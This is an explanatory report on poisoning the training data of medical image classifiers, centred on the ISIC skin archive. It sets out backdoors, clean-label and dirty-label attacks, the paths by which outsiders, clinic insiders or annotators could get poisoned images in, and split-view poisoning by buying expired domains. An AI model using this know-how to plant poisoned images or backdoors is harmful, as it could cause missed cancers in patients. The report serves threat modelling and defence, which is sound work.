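# Data poisoning of public medical image datasets: who can alter the training data, and what an attacker must know about it

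## What is data poisoning, and what must a threat model for an image dataset state?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Attacks on spam filters followed. Most of the later research concerns programs that classify images, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers.

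Data poisoning is a natural concern in medical imaging. Collecting and labelling images takes time and money, so developers often get them from outside sources. For skin disease, one public source is the open archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. It downloads 25,000 images from a public archive and adds 5,000 of its own. The downloaded images include 100 poisoned ones that an attacker got the archive to accept. The poison count is the number of poisoned images in the training set, in this case 100. The poisoning rate is that count divided by the size of the training set, which is 0.33% of the hospital's 30,000 images, or 0.4% if only the public images are counted.

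### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker can interfere

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. An image classifier is a formula that takes in this grid and outputs a label, here "melanoma" or "benign". Its output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe training as adjusting the weights ω of a classifier F until F(ω, X) ≈ Y, given images X and labels Y. The training program starts with random weights or those of an earlier model. It computes a label for each image, uses a loss function to measure how far its answers are from the dataset's labels, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats these steps many times.

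An image model learns what a melanoma looks like from labeled examples, not from a written description. A poisoner exploits the fact that training picks up whatever pixel pattern goes along with the label, whether or not it makes medical sense, and that it treats every label as true.

Poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, which leaves training alone. In an adversarial example, the attacker changes one input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong answer. At the hospital, this would mean tampering with a patient's photograph on its way to the classifier, while poisoning would mean tampering, perhaps years earlier, with the photographs from which the classifier learned. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that an adversarial example is useless to an attacker who cannot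 alter the input in question. In their example, an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app cannot edit the app, but can try to poison the detector's training data so that it classifies the app as malware.

### What the attacker may want

An attacker's crudest aim is to reduce a model's overall accuracy. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on seven small datasets. When they gave wrong labels to randomly chosen examples, up to 10% of the training data, mean test accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.90. A more elaborate attack, by an attacker who knew everything about the system, reduced it to 0.88. The networks were tiny, with one inner layer of ten neurons and 100 to 300 training examples. None of the datasets held medical images, though one held breast-cancer records with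 30 numbers per case, and random wrong labels reduced accuracy there from 0.96 to 0.93. Ten per cent of the hospital's training set would be 3,000 images, thirty times as many as the attacker has. Ordinary performance monitoring would also usually reveal a large drop, as Vassilev and colleagues note. For both reasons, this looks like the least worrying aim for a medical archive.

A second aim is to cause an error on one chosen image while leaving the model's other predictions unchanged. For example, an attacker may want the model to classify a particular patient's melanoma as benign without altering that patient's photograph. The attacker usually needs to know the photograph beforehand. Cinà and colleagues observe that an attack built for specific test images should not be expected to work on others, even others of the same class. This makes the attack harder to use in a clinic, where a new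 picture of the same mole under different light is a new image.

The attacker can also target a group of patients. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a "subpopulation", which the attacker defines by shared features or by similarity in the model's internal representation. The number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the size of the group. Patients with melanoma on dark skin would be such a group, if the attacker could find enough examples.

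The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. BadNets (2017), the first published version, pasted a small patch into some of the training images and changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted. The model learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Triggers can also be physical objects. Other researchers have poisoned face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers, so a coloured sticker next to a mole is at least conceivable.

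Researchers judge a targeted error or a backdoor by both its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Where each trial has a single target image, this is the share of trials that worked. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. A backdoor that works every time but lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points would probably be noticed in the hospital's own tests. Suciu and colleagues measure this effect as the ratio of the poisoned model's performance to the clean model's, and remark that the better the clean model is, the smaller the drop an attacker can cause before someone becomes suspicious.

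An attack's success rate depends heavily on how the victim trains the model, so a hospital can learn little from a rate quoted without the training procedure. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt four published attacks and tested them on a benchmark of small everyday pictures. In settings close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. When the researchers trained the victim model with random flips and crops of its images, a routine step that the original tests had left out, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%.

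### Dirty labels and clean labels

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images have wrong labels. For example, the attacker adds a photograph of a melanoma to the archive with the label "benign". The simplest form, label flipping, changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct to a reviewer, and the attacker makes small changes to the image.

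An attacker cannot always choose the labels. Suciu and colleagues point out that a malware author can submit a file to a company that trains a detector, but the company's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. A contributor to an image archive is in much the same position if experts assign or confirm the diagnosis. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues call the clean-label backdoor the more realistic threat model, though they add that it typically needs more poisoned images to work. They define clean-label attacks by the attacker's lack of control over labels, which is slightly different from defining them by whether a reviewer would accept the resulting images and labels.

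The reviewer's check is the harder one for an attack to pass. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined images produced by attacks described as clean-label and found some that any reviewer would reject. One method had made a cat unrecognisable, and another had covered an aeroplane in heavy noise. When they limited the change in each pixel value to 8 out of 255, every attack they tested became less effective. Calling an attack "clean-label" therefore doesn't establish that its images would pass review, and for skin images a dermatologist would have to check.

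### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, against which one can judge an attack or a defence. Cinà and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues both sort such statements under goal, knowledge and capability. For an image dataset it helps to be more specific, and four parts are enough:

1. The attacker's goal: general damage, an error on a chosen image or group, or a backdoor, together with the wrong answer the attacker is after.
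2. Read access, the ability to see the training data or part of it.
3. Write access, the ability to add images, alter existing ones or change labels. These are three separate powers, and an attacker may hold one without the others. The number of images matters too.
4. Control over the input at the time of use, meaning the ability to change the image that the finished model will judge.

The fourth part separates a backdoor from the other aims. A backdoor does nothing until somebody puts the trigger into an image. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. In the hospital case, the attacker must get 100 images into the archive and later, in a different building, get the sticker onto a patient's skin or the pattern into the file. A targeted error doesn't need this second step, but the attacker must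 know the target in advance, which is a form of reading. The people who can meet one of these requirements will often not be the people who can meet the other.

How much of the training data an attacker must see depends on the attack method. Grosse and colleagues note that a rough idea of the data can be enough. The attacker may need only some images of the right kind, even if the victim did not train on them.

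### Adding images is a weaker assumption than altering them

Write access hides a distinction that changes how believable an attack is. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, separate an attacker who can only add poisoned data from one who can change the data the victim already holds. If D is the clean training set and P the poisoned images, the first attacker leaves the victim to choose weights w that minimise

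loss(D ∪ P, w).

An attacker who can only add images leaves all of D in place. In the hospital's case, training on the 29,900 honest images still moves the weights towards the right answers, so the 100 poisoned images must either counteract that effect or cause an error that the honest images don't correct. However many images this attacker adds, the poisoned share never reaches 100%. The second attacker can rewrite D, in principle all of it, and can also remove the images that would have corrected the error.

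Adding data is also the weaker assumption in practice. It requires only a victim who gathers data that strangers send in or leave on the web. Altering the victim's data assumes that the attacker has already broken into the victim's store, which Lu and colleagues call "perhaps less realistic". An intruder with that much access to a hospital's systems might well have simpler ways to do harm. Altering is the natural assumption in one setting, where a data owner changes their own images before release so that nobody can train a useful model on them. The owner is defending the data and already has access to it.

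Published threat models do not always distinguish adding images from altering existing ones. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes an adversary who "contaminates a public training dataset" by introducing malicious samples, which suggests adding. In its formal definition, however, the attacker picks a random fraction of the existing training set, perturbs each chosen image and replaces its label with the target class. This is convenient for an experiment because the size of the dataset stays fixed, and at a rate of 0.33% the arithmetic is almost the same as for adding images. But the attacker needs much more access. A random draw of 100 from the hospital's 30,000 images would include about 17 of the hospital's own, which no contributor to a public archive can alter, and the attacker would also have to overwrite labels. The result may carry over to an attacker who only adds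 images, but this would have to be shown.

### Public to read, closed to write

Publishing a dataset gives everyone read access but gives almost no one write access. Anybody can download and study the 25,000 archive images, but changing the archive's contents takes an accepted contribution, a position inside the organisation or a break-in. The phrase "a public dataset" tends to blur this difference. Suciu and colleagues formally distinguished the set of features in a single example that an attacker can read from the set that the attacker can modify. The same distinction applies to a whole collection of images.

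Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that researchers often assume the attacker knows too much and can alter too much of the training data. The criticism about knowledge is much weaker for a public medical archive. An attacker can read up to 25,000 of the hospital's 30,000 training images, but can't read the 5,000 private ones and may have to guess which public ones the hospital used. The criticism about alteration still applies. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company that exposes 1% of its data, which is less than most academic attacks require, and the hospital's attacker can alter only a third of that share. When Cinà and colleagues sorted published attacks by the amount of poison, their lowest band ran up to 10%.

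Poisoning outside the laboratory has mostly happened to services that accepted material from the public. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult to mount in the real world, but they list three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples that someone submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. Cinà and colleagues add a case with images, in which extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search. The first three services also kept updating on what they received, so attackers could watch a live system and respond to it. They cannot do this when a hospital trains on a single download, and their images must be in the archive before the hospital downloads it.

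A threat model therefore needs separate arguments for read access and write access. If a dataset is public, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can read it, but not that an attacker can write to it. To justify write access, one would have to show how an outsider could get 100 images accepted, what labels they would carry, and who would check them. These details depend on the particular archive's upload process.

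## How does an image enter a public medical archive, and who can tamper with it there?

A new image enters the ISIC Archive when someone with an account uploads it under an institution's name and ISIC publishes it after a final review. *From Principles to Practice*, a 2025 workshop slide deck by Kurtansky, one of the archive's administrators, lists 549,575 public images, 53 public datasets and 10,592 users. Embargoed images, which ISIC stores but does not show to general users, bring the total to 1,203,229 images.

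More than half of the archive is therefore closed to outside readers. ISIC gives nobody special access to private images or to the hidden diagnoses of a test set, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Of the public images, 73% (401,059) are small crops from whole-body photographs in one training set from a 2024 competition, according to ISIC's list of collections. A hospital that trains on dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken with an instrument that removes the skin's surface reflection, has a smaller pool of more than 120,000, according to *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025). If the hospital used all of them, 100 poisoned images would make up about 0.08% of the set.

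### From account to publication

Anyone can open an ISIC account, but ISIC files every upload under a "contributor", meaning an institution. In its example, images from one doctor's clinic go under "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center". The uploader selects or creates a contributor, then selects or creates a cohort, the dataset the images will belong to. A new cohort needs a name, a description, a Creative Commons licence and an attribution line.

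The uploader then sends a compressed folder of images and a spreadsheet of metadata, the written facts about each image. After that, they email ISIC's support address, and ISIC does "a final review before publishing to The Archive". The uploader can ask for an embargo of up to a year, or longer by special request, for example until a journal accepts the paper about the dataset. Each image gets its permanent identifier only on publication, according to the ISIC (2024) data dictionary.

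The spreadsheet matters as much as the images because it contains the labels. An archive record has fields for whether the lesion is benign or malignant, for a diagnosis at up to five levels of detail, and for the method used to confirm that diagnosis. In ISIC's sample records, the confirmation method is "histopathology", the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. So a contributor whom ISIC accepts supplies both the image and its label, unlike the malware author in the earlier example. This makes a dirty-label attack possible in principle, if the review lets it through.

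Small uploads are also common. ISIC invites contributions ranging from a single rare case to a whole research dataset, and one of its published collections has only 15 images, all from one study, so a batch of 100 would not look suspicious because of its size alone.

### What the reviewers check

ISIC states that it screens all incoming images for privacy and quality. Most images come with clinical metadata, which ISIC says recognised melanoma experts have vetted. Skin cancer experts have also marked up a subset of the images. The *ISIC project* page on dermoscopedia, an online reference work on dermoscopy, has almost the same sentences and dates from when the archive held about 23,500 images. The public archive has since grown more than twentyfold. ISIC may well have kept up the vetting, but a description written for a much smaller archive is weak evidence of how it handles new images today.

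The training set for ISIC's 2020 competition is much better documented. *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020) describes how six clinical centres built it, with 33,126 images from 2,056 patients. The team reviewed the pathology report behind every malignant label, and a dermoscopy expert checked the image to see whether the diagnosis was plausible. Two expert reviewers also examined the images in sets of 30 that shared a diagnosis and flagged any that seemed out of place. They removed 2.7% of the images they reviewed because the labels might be wrong.

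This kind of check can catch a dirty label, since a melanoma among 29 harmless moles may well stand out. It is much less suited to catching a clean-label attack, because the reviewer would have to notice a slight change in the pixels. The reviewers spent an average of 4 seconds on a set in which they flagged one image. That is long enough for a trained reviewer to spot the wrong disease, but probably not a faint pattern.

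A reviewer can't check most of the labels in this set against pathology reports. All 584 melanomas and 1,424 benign lesions were biopsied, but the other 31,118 lesions, or 94%, were labeled benign without a biopsy. This is normal practice, since doctors don't remove every mole that looks harmless. ISIC lists expert agreement and follow-up over time as the alternatives to biopsy, and Rotemberg and colleagues accepted a lesion as benign if it went at least six months without malignant change. A false "melanoma" label can therefore be checked against a pathology report, while a false "benign" label often has to be checked against this other evidence. The benign labels matter most to an attacker who wants a model to miss cancers, because the model could learn from them to classify melanomas as harmless.

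Diagnoses in other ISIC datasets are better supported. In MILK10k, which ISIC published in 2025, doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the 5,240 lesions. Whether a diagnosis in the archive has a pathology report therefore depends on the dataset, and a developer can check each image's confirmation field. But that field records what the contributor reported, so it doesn't show that anyone at ISIC saw the pathology report.

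A clerical error during the transfer into the archive also let 425 pixel-for-pixel duplicates into the 2020 set. ISIC has since published a list of them. The error was accidental, but it shows that unintended images can pass from clinic to public dataset despite considerable checking.

ISIC's upload instructions don't state how ISIC confirms that an account holder works for the institution named, what the final review covers, or whether the reviewer compares diagnoses with pathology reports. It is also unclear whether the experts who vet the metadata belong to ISIC or to the contributing clinics. These omissions aren't evidence of a gap in ISIC's checks, because an archive can run checks that it doesn't publish, possibly for good reason. An analyst therefore can't tell from the instructions whether an outsider could get 100 poisoned images accepted.

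### Which datasets a new upload can reach

Suppose ISIC did publish the 100 images. Whether the hospital trains on them depends on which download it uses.

The growing archive is the exposed part because a developer who searches ISIC's gallery, or fetches images through its programming interface, gets whatever is public that day. ISIC also manages an open copy on Amazon's cloud service. The copy's entry in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, *International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) Archive*, gives its update frequency as "Upon new data ingest from contributors" and offers automatic notices of new data. A new upload could enter a training set by any of these paths once any embargo on it ends.

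ISIC offers its old competition sets, from 2016 to 2020, as fixed downloads, so an image that someone uploads to the archive this year won't appear in them. The 2019 training set has 25,331 images, almost exactly the number that the hospital in the running example took from a public archive. They come from three sources, in Barcelona, Vienna and New York, and some of the Vienna group's images originated in Australia. ISIC itself can still change the files, as it did when it issued corrections for the 2020 set.

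The same is true of HAM10000, a widely used 2018 dataset from Vienna and Queensland. Its training set has 10,015 images, while ISIC's collection of the same name has 11,720, the total of the training, validation and test images for the main classification task in the 2018 competition. An attacker today can view the collection's public images but cannot add to it by uploading to the archive.

Collections are named selections of images already in the archive, and any researcher can make one. A new upload joins an existing collection only if somebody adds it. When a collection gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that papers can cite, ISIC also keeps what Kurtansky calls "Frozen ZIPs", files that later changes to the archive don't affect. Kurtansky counts 17 dataset DOIs. The list of collections shows no ISIC DOI for HAM10000 or the competition sets, so their age and fixed membership, rather than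 the DOI scheme, protect them from new uploads.

Freezing a dataset prevents later changes but doesn't remove poisoned images already in it. In October 2025 researchers published ISIC-DICM-17K, a collection of 17,060 images, half of them melanomas, selected from the archive's gallery. They could have chosen any image that was public at the time. If one of the images they chose had been poisoned, the frozen file under the collection's DOI would still contain it. Images uploaded since then could still be selected for future collections.

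It is hard to say how many developers use the growing archive and how many use the old sets. Abhishek and colleagues cite a survey in which 168 of 177 papers on outlining skin lesions used at least one ISIC dataset, but that count doesn't separate the two. Their own dataset draws on both, with 11,081 of its 14,967 images appearing in none of the past competitions.

### How other collections take in images

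Unlike ISIC, whose contributors are institutions, the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) took images directly from the public. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*. They showed advertisements to adults in the United States who were searching for skin complaints on a phone. People who clicked and gave consent could send one to three photographs. The project received 5,749 submissions in 251 days.

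A trained team then removed identifying details and marked 118 submissions, about 2%, that were spam or showed no skin condition. Further filtering removed 267 duplicates and 331 submissions with possible images of children or pornographic content, which left 5,033 contributions with 10,408 images. The researchers also ran a reverse web search to exclude pictures that were already public. These filters address junk, borrowed pictures and privacy, but not a genuine photograph of a rash with a faint pattern added to it. The 2% figure doesn't measure that kind of tampering, because it counts ordinary nuisance submissions rather than attempts to get altered images accepted.

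Uploaders to SCIN could not choose the diagnosis, but they could influence it by describing their symptoms. Ten dermatologists labelled the submissions. Three reviewed each of the first 750 that came with health and demographic details, and one reviewed each of the rest. Dermatologists could offer a diagnosis for 93% of cases with ten self-reported facts and three reviewers, but for only 59% with no such facts and a single reviewer. Uploading images to SCIN would be almost useless for attacking the melanoma classifier in the running example, because growths of every kind, harmless and malignant, make up less than 5% of the dataset.

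Curated archives, by contrast, review datasets before accepting them. The Cancer Imaging Archive holds radiology and tissue images, and researchers who want to add a dataset apply to an Advisory Group. The group asks how much the dataset would help other researchers reproduce results, and whether it fills a gap, is new, and is large enough to support conclusions. Slides from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), which funds the archive, describe a monthly evaluation with the institute's own expert reviewers. The submission agreement is with an organisation, not an individual. A team also inspects every image, and one stated aim is to remove protected health information, according to *The Cancer Imaging Archive*, an NCI Cancer Imaging Program web page archived in 2013. A stranger with 100 images would have trouble even getting considered. However, the published questions concern scientific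 value, and a dataset can be valuable and still contain altered images.

The BioImage Archive, a European archive for biological images, works more like a self-service deposit. A researcher registers, uploads files with a list that describes them, fills in a form and sets a release date. The submission guide covers scope, file formats and description at length but doesn't mention expert review of the images themselves, though staff may still review them.

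Some image collections were assembled faster and more loosely during the pandemic. Cohen (2020) began collecting chest X-rays within weeks of the first outbreaks outside China. The first 123 images came from websites and publications, according to the abstract of *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020). The instructions in the *covid-chestxray-dataset* repository listed direct submission as "coming soon" and asked readers to point out missing publications. Outsiders could therefore suggest a source, but the maintainers extracted the images, so an attacker would have had to get an image published somewhere before it could enter the collection.

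A second volunteer collection did take images from contributors. The COVID-Net team asked people to submit X-rays through Figure 1, a service where clinicians share cases. The team was building the collection as part of COVIDx, a larger dataset for training its own models, so an image accepted into the collection would also have entered COVIDx.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also built its COVID-19 database, RICORD, quickly, but with less open submission. According to RSNA's *RICORD resources*, an authorised signatory at each hospital had to sign an agreement before the hospital sent anything. The images then went to a staging site, where RSNA had them organised, checked and annotated before release, with expert radiologists supplying the labels.

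| Collection | Who may submit | Who labels | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC Archive, per ISIC | Account holders, under an institution's name | The contributor, in the metadata file; melanoma experts vet the metadata | ISIC, before publication; details not public in the upload guide |
| SCIN, per Ward and colleagues | US adults who saw an advertisement | One to three dermatologists from a pool of ten | A trained team and software, for spam, privacy, duplicates and safety |
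| The Cancer Imaging Archive | Organisations, after an application | Varies by dataset | Advisory Group for value; curators for privacy and quality |
| BioImage Archive | Registered researchers | The submitter, or a later annotator | No expert content review named in the submission guide |
| COVID-19 collection by Cohen | Outsiders may suggest publications | Maintainers, working from published cases | Maintainers |
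| Figure 1 collection, per COVID-Net | Contributors through Figure 1 | Not named in the invitation | Not named in the invitation |
| RICORD, per RSNA | Hospitals with a signed agreement | Expert radiologists | RSNA, at a staging site |

### The outside uploader

An outsider who uploads to an archive can add images but can't change the ones already there, which is the weaker of the two kinds of write access that Lu and colleagues distinguished. Uploaders to the ISIC Archive also supply the labels, but in SCIN dermatologists assign them, so an outsider there would have to use clean-label poisoning or hope that a dermatologist mislabels an image. SCIN accepted at most three images per submission, so adding 100 images would have taken at least 34 submissions to a project that received a median of 22 a day from the whole country.

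The number of registered users is a poor measure of how many people can add images to the archive, since most of ISIC's 10,592 users presumably registered to download them. An account lets a person propose images, but those images can poison the training data only after ISIC publishes them.

### The insider at a contributing clinic

A person who handles images at a clinic can add, alter and relabel images, but only in that clinic's own data and only before the data leave the clinic.

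Quite a few people at a contributing hospital can choose or change what the archive receives. Rotemberg and colleagues report that medical student research fellows at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose the clearest image of each lesion. Staff in Vienna searched the clinic's database and matched pathology reports to removed lesions by hand, and three expert dermatologists in Barcelona checked the images for quality and correct labels. These steps guard against honest error, but anyone who carries them out could also use them to tamper with the data. The files then arrive under the name of a hospital that ISIC knows, so checking the contributor's identity would not reveal the tampering. Colleagues are more likely to catch it, at least where several people look at the same images.

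An insider could also tamper with far more than 100 images. Barcelona's BCN20000 collection has 18,946, and Barcelona is one of only three sources of the 2019 competition set. The insider would have had to act before ISIC released that set, though. Someone who joins the same clinic today can influence its next contribution, but has no more control than an outside uploader over files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

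### The annotator

An annotator chooses the labels for the training images but cannot alter the images, so they cannot add a new trigger to them. To create a backdoor, the annotator would have to tie it to a feature that the images already contain.

How many labels an annotator can corrupt depends on how many they decide alone. In SCIN, if the ten dermatologists shared the work equally, each would have been the only labeller for more than 400 contributions. That is well above the 100 poisoned images in the running example, though the victim would have to be training a model for rashes. Annotators can also come from outside the project that publishes the images. The BioImage Archive has a separate route for submitting annotations to somebody else's dataset, and an outside company drew boxes around the lungs in Cohen's X-rays.

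Abhishek and colleagues give the most detailed account of the people who annotate ISIC images. They gathered 17,684 outlines of skin lesions, which 16 people had drawn by hand, made with software help, or accepted from a program. Six of them account for 13,748 of the outlines, and novices did about 30% of the reviewing. An outline marks where a lesion ends and carries no diagnosis, so a false one harms a model that learns to trace lesions but affects a melanoma classifier only if the developer uses outlines to prepare the images. ISIC's current programming interface doesn't supply the outlines, which must be downloaded separately, so a hospital that takes only images and diagnoses never receives them.

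A dishonest outline would be hard to tell from a careless one. There is only one outline for 12,573 of the images, so it can't be compared with another. Another 2,394 images have between two and five outlines. On 236 of these, the annotators' average overlap was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical outlines, even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to deceive.

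## How can a dataset be altered after it has been published?

The data a user downloads can differ from the published version if the dataset consists of links to other people's websites, if the user gets a copy from somebody else, or if an intruder gets into the server that stores it. An archive's reviewers don't check any of these changes, and the last two can affect even old, fixed datasets that no longer accept uploads. ISIC avoids the problem with links by distributing the image files themselves, as with *ISIC-DICM-17K*, but several other medical datasets distribute links instead.

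### Links whose content changes

Some publishers release a list of web addresses, with a label or caption for each, and leave users to download the images. They may do this because storage costs too much or because they have no right to copy the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on such lists called split-view poisoning.

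Each entry in the list pairs the address of an image with its label or caption. A developer downloads the image after the curator has seen it, perhaps years later, and gets whatever the server returns at that time. If an attacker has gained control of the address in the meantime, the server can return a different image even though the list is unchanged.

Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. If a dataset is published as a list of links, an attacker can therefore buy lapsed domains and alter the images at those addresses without breaking into the victim's storage. The attacker can't alter images at other addresses this way.

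The attacker can't edit the labels in the list, but can still make them wrong by replacing the images. For example, an address labeled "benign" could return a photograph of a melanoma, which amounts to a dirty-label attack.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets was hosted on expired domains that an attacker could have bought. Seven of the datasets paired web images with captions, and three contained faces of well-known people. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, from two data centres in May and August 2022, found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale.

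In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the list, or about 200,000 images, for $1,000, and about 40,000 images for $60. The share on expired domains was higher in older lists, such as PubFig, from 2010, where it was 6.48%. Across the ten datasets, the share an attacker could have controlled for $1,000 ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% according to the paper's table, and from 0.02% to 0.79% according to its text. Domains can expire even before a list is published, because curators can take a year to build one. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of it for $1,000.

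Such an attack affects only people who download the images after the takeover. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded the images. They logged each request and answered it with "not found". In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether replacing images without changing their captions would affect a model trained on them. The test used a local copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the total. The trained model misclassified the chosen target image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. These figures come from a model that learns to match images with captions, so they don't predict how the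 attacks would affect a hospital's two-label classifier.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. One dataset had a single such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements.

### What has changed since

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher add a cryptographic hash for each image to the list. A hash is a short string computed from the exact contents of a file, so changing even one pixel changes the hash. The download program discards any image that doesn't match its listed hash.

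After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the datasets added such hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, did not include hashes.

Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. The researchers had kept the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and recompress images, which changes their hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded about 60% of the images still online.

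A perceptual hash changes little or not at all when an edit leaves an image looking the same, so it gives little protection against poisoning. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, and a clean-label attack makes only small changes anyway.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Frontrunning, the second attack in the paper, suits an attacker whose changes to a page will soon be corrected. The main example is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently.

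The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider can estimate from the previous snapshot when the next one will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues' estimates were mostly within about 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed. To allow for uncertainty in that reconstruction, they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour. About 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's edit history came more than an hour after the bad edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

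The researchers calculated these figures from past records and made no edits. They expect that account blocks and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They suggested to Wikipedia that it could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time.

The attack depends on material going public before anyone has reviewed it. ISIC reviews images before publishing them, so an uploader has no gap between publication and review to exploit. A medical dataset that collected social media posts on a known schedule would be much closer to the Wikipedia case.

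### Medical datasets made of links

Fitzpatrick17k is the clearest case in dermatology. It has 16,577 clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, labelled by condition and skin type. According to *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021), 12,672 of the photographs come from the online atlas DermaAmin and 3,905 from another, Atlas Dermatologico. In the dataset's README, Groh and colleagues tell users to download each image from the address in the annotation file or request a link to the full set through a form.

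The researchers who published the file therefore control the labels, while the owners of two websites control the linked images. LAION-400M's images, by contrast, are spread over millions of domains. If, as with LAION-400M, an attacker could buy domains hosting 0.05% of the images, they would control about 12 in a list of 25,000 skin images, well short of the 100 in the running example. With Fitzpatrick17k, an attacker would need control of at least one of the two websites to alter any of the linked images, and control of DermaAmin alone would give them 76% of the dataset. There is no sign that either website has served altered images, and the owners of a working website have no obvious reason to let its domain lapse.

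The annotation file has a column headed "md5hash". Judging by its name, it probably contains a fingerprint of each image computed with MD5, an older hash function. The README doesn't mention the column or tell users to check their downloads against it, so a user who only follows the instructions would not notice a swapped image.

If the column holds hashes of the original files, comparing them with hashes of the current files would reveal any later change to an image, malicious or not, though not changes made before the researchers collected it. A skilled person can also create two different files with the same MD5 hash, but this would help only someone who had prepared both versions from the start, such as a dishonest atlas owner. Someone who later bought the domain would have to create a file that matched the hash of an existing photograph, which remains impractical.

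Users can also ask Groh and colleagues for their copy and compare it with the images the websites return. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) corrected errors in Fitzpatrick17k in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, but their Zenodo record lists the corrected version as a metadata file, so users still have to get the photographs elsewhere.

OpenPath pairs pathology images with the text of Twitter posts. A user who rebuilds it from the posts depends on the people who wrote them and on the platform, now called X. The platform's domain isn't going to expire, so an attacker can't use the cheapest form of split-view poisoning, which is to buy an expired domain. People can delete their posts but can't ordinarily put a new picture at the address of an old one, so the usual change would be a missing image, which a download program reports as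 an error. It would be more effective for an attacker to post altered images before the curators collect them, because the attacker would then also write the accompanying text.

Quilt-1M takes most of its image–text pairs from teaching videos on YouTube, which their uploaders control. An uploader can't swap one video for another, because the replacement gets a new address, but they can trim an existing video. If a dataset user's program finds frames by timestamp, cutting ten seconds from the beginning would pair every later caption with the wrong frame. An ordinary file hash would do little to detect this, because YouTube supplies the same video in several compressed forms. A pathologist might notice that the tissue no longer fits the caption, but few people building a model would look at enough frames to notice.

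Other datasets take figures and captions from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of journal articles. Of these sources, it looks the hardest to change unnoticed. To change a published figure, an outsider would have to get the journal to issue a correction, which normally comes with a public notice, or break into the library's systems. An outsider could more plausibly publish a paper with altered figures, but that is slow, and reviewers would read the paper first.

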